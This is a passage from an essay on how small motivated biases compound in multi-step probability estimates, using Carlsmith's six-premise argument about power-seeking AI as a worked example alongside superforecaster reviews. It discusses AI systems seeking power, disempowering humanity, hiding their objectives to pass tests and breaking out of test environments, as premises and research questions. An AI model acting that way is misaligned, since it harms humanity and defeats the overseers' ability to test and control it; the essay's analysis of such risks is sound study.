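Carlsmith's report shows how a small bias could matter when an estimate has several parts. He split the risk into six premises about what would happen by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities:

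0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, so the 5 percent no longer represents his view. The earlier estimate is still a useful worked example because he published every step.

Suppose two people share Carlsmith's original beliefs but have opposite stakes. One wants a high estimate, and her stake multiplies her odds on every premise by 1.5. The other wants a low estimate, and his stake divides his odds on each by 1.5. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, chosen because it is close to Mayraz's 1.4. Nobody has measured it for questions like these.

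The table shows the result. Its last column gives the median answers to the same questions in 2023 from a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Odds × 1.5 | Odds ÷ 1.5 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 74% | 55% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 86% | 73% | 90% |
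| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 31% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 74% | 55% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

No premise's probability shifts by more than 10 percentage points, and most shift by less. But one person ends up at 11.2 percent and the other at 2.0 percent, so the first thinks a catastrophe is almost six times as likely as the second does. If the same stakes had shifted only the final estimate of 5.1 percent, the two would have reached 7.5 and 3.5 percent.

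Each shift looks harmless on its own. Someone who says 50 percent instead of 40 for the difficulty of building safe systems needs little justification, since nobody can show that 40 is right. Carlsmith's own uncertainty was much greater than these shifts. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, his total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A stake could therefore have an effect as large as the one in the table without anyone being able to detect it from any single estimate he gave.

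The report's reviewers differed from Carlsmith's estimate by much more than a factor of 1.5. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and Nate Soares of MIRI, and 21 superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment. The superforecasters put the overall probability at about 1 percent, a fifth of Carlsmith's figure. Their median answers to the separate premises multiply to only 0.2 percent. The two figures can differ because a group's medians for each premise need not multiply to its overall median.

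The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith had. They expected such systems to arrive, people to want them and safe ones to be hard to build. Almost all the disagreement was about what would happen next. Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of human control, while the superforecasters gave 5 percent, which lowers the odds by a factor of almost 13. That is far more than the assumed bias, so different readings of the evidence seem a better explanation than a small stake shifting the estimate for every premise. The superforecasters may have had more faith in warning shots, or Carlsmith, who had spent years on the subject, may have found it easier to imagine how humans could lose control.

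Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the superforecasters' work and solicited the other reviews. The payment may have given the superforecasters a reason to please Open Philanthropy, but their overall estimate was not high.

### Would the shifts really add up?

The example assumes that a stake pushes every premise the same way, but real interests may not. A shareholder in an AI company might want to believe that the technology will be powerful and popular, but also that people can control it. They would then raise their estimates for the first two premises and lower those for the other four. With the same factor of 1.5, their total would be 3.1 percent, instead of the 2.0 percent that comes from lowering all six. Someone with the opposite wishes would reach 7.2 percent, instead of the 11.2 percent that comes from raising all six. Much of the bias would cancel, but the two totals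 would still differ by a factor of more than two.

The total can also act as a check. With a factor of 5 instead of 1.5, the two people would end up at 45 and 0.04 percent, and either might find the answer absurd and go back to the premises. The smaller shifts would give them no such warning, because 2 and 11 percent both look plausible beside published estimates. If a person rechecks her premises only when she dislikes the total, the check becomes another form of selective scrutiny.

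Carlsmith did check his total in a more even-handed way. He restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He also wrote versions that estimate the chance of things going well, in case the gloomy framing had influenced him. Dividing the odds of each of the three premises by 1.5 gives a total of 2.1 percent, almost the same as before, but multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 9.0 percent instead of 11.2. Using fewer premises would leave somewhat less room for a high estimate, but it would also hide some of the assumptions from critics.

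Publishing the premises lets other people challenge them one at a time. A reviewer who sees the table, and not just "5 percent", can ask why a trillion-dollar disaster would so often lead to the loss of control. In the study by Mark Schweizer that Spamann cites, estimating each input separately removed people's bias instead of multiplying it. Those participants had a defined case and a formula that combined their answers, so the result may not carry over to an estimate about 2070. But it does show that splitting an estimate into parts won't necessarily increase a person's bias.

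Reviewers are better at catching one large error than six small ones. If the engineer put the chance of a defective foundation at 1 percent when comparable dams suggest 20, a colleague would object, but he would have no grounds to object if she gave 31 percent instead of 40 for a premise about AI systems that don't exist yet. Even if he suspected that all six of her figures leaned the same way, he couldn't show it without knowing what they should have been.

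Errors without any motive can also bias the total. Carlsmith lists several worries about multiplying probabilities in this way. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result. They may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. For example, losing control of AI systems might seem more likely in a world where they had already caused a trillion dollars of damage than it did in 2021. And a catastrophe could happen in some way that the six premises leave out. All three errors would make the total too low. Soares objected that it may be more natural to think of many separate routes to catastrophe than of a single route that requires every premise to be true.

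A low figure built from many premises might therefore reflect a wish, the arithmetic of long chains or a good argument.

### Evidence that would leave less room for bias

If further progress made it certain that the powerful systems Carlsmith describes will exist, his total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, and the estimates of the two people with opposite stakes would become 15.2 and 3.5 percent. The higher estimate would be 4.3 times the lower one, down from almost six times, but the gap in percentage points would be wider because the remaining bias would apply to a larger risk. Better evidence about what AI can do may therefore leave people disagreeing more strongly about whether it is dangerous.

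Evidence about control would narrow the gap more. If researchers could settle how hard it is to build safe systems, and how likely a serious failure is to end in the loss of human control, the higher figure would be only about 2.2 times the lower one. But tests and incidents are most ambiguous on these questions.

Researchers would learn more from tests if they could see a model's objectives instead of inferring them from its behavior. Carlsmith makes this point about deception, arguing that without a deep understanding of a system's objectives, good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave once people rely on it. In the earlier example, a pass had a likelihood ratio of either 3 or 1, depending on whether a dangerous model could hide its objectives. A reliable way to detect hidden objectives would settle which ratio to use, so neither side could choose the one it preferred.

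People could also agree on what an incident would mean before it happens. Suppose optimists and pessimists write down how likely they think it is that agents will break out of a test within the next year, and how likely it is that the agents' developers will notice within a day. Neither side could then easily decide afterwards that the event was what it had expected. They may still disagree about the likelihood ratio, but they will have chosen it before they knew which answer would suit them.

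Forecasts of smaller disasters would give people a record that others could check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an event by 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Such an event would test these forecasts directly but be weaker evidence about extinction, because some forecasters expect a disaster of that size to prompt protections that prevent a larger one.

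The passage of time alone would mostly test the highest estimates. Suppose humanity survives three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who had put the chance of extinction over that period at 1 percent would have given survival a 99 percent probability, and someone who had put it at 70 percent would have given survival 30 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 3.3 in favour of the lower estimate. Ten years of survival would favour an estimate of 1 percent for the decade over one of 10 percent by a ratio of only 1.1. A person who says 10 percent today, whether from good judgment or because of a stake, could keep saying it for most of her career without being proved wrong by survival alone.
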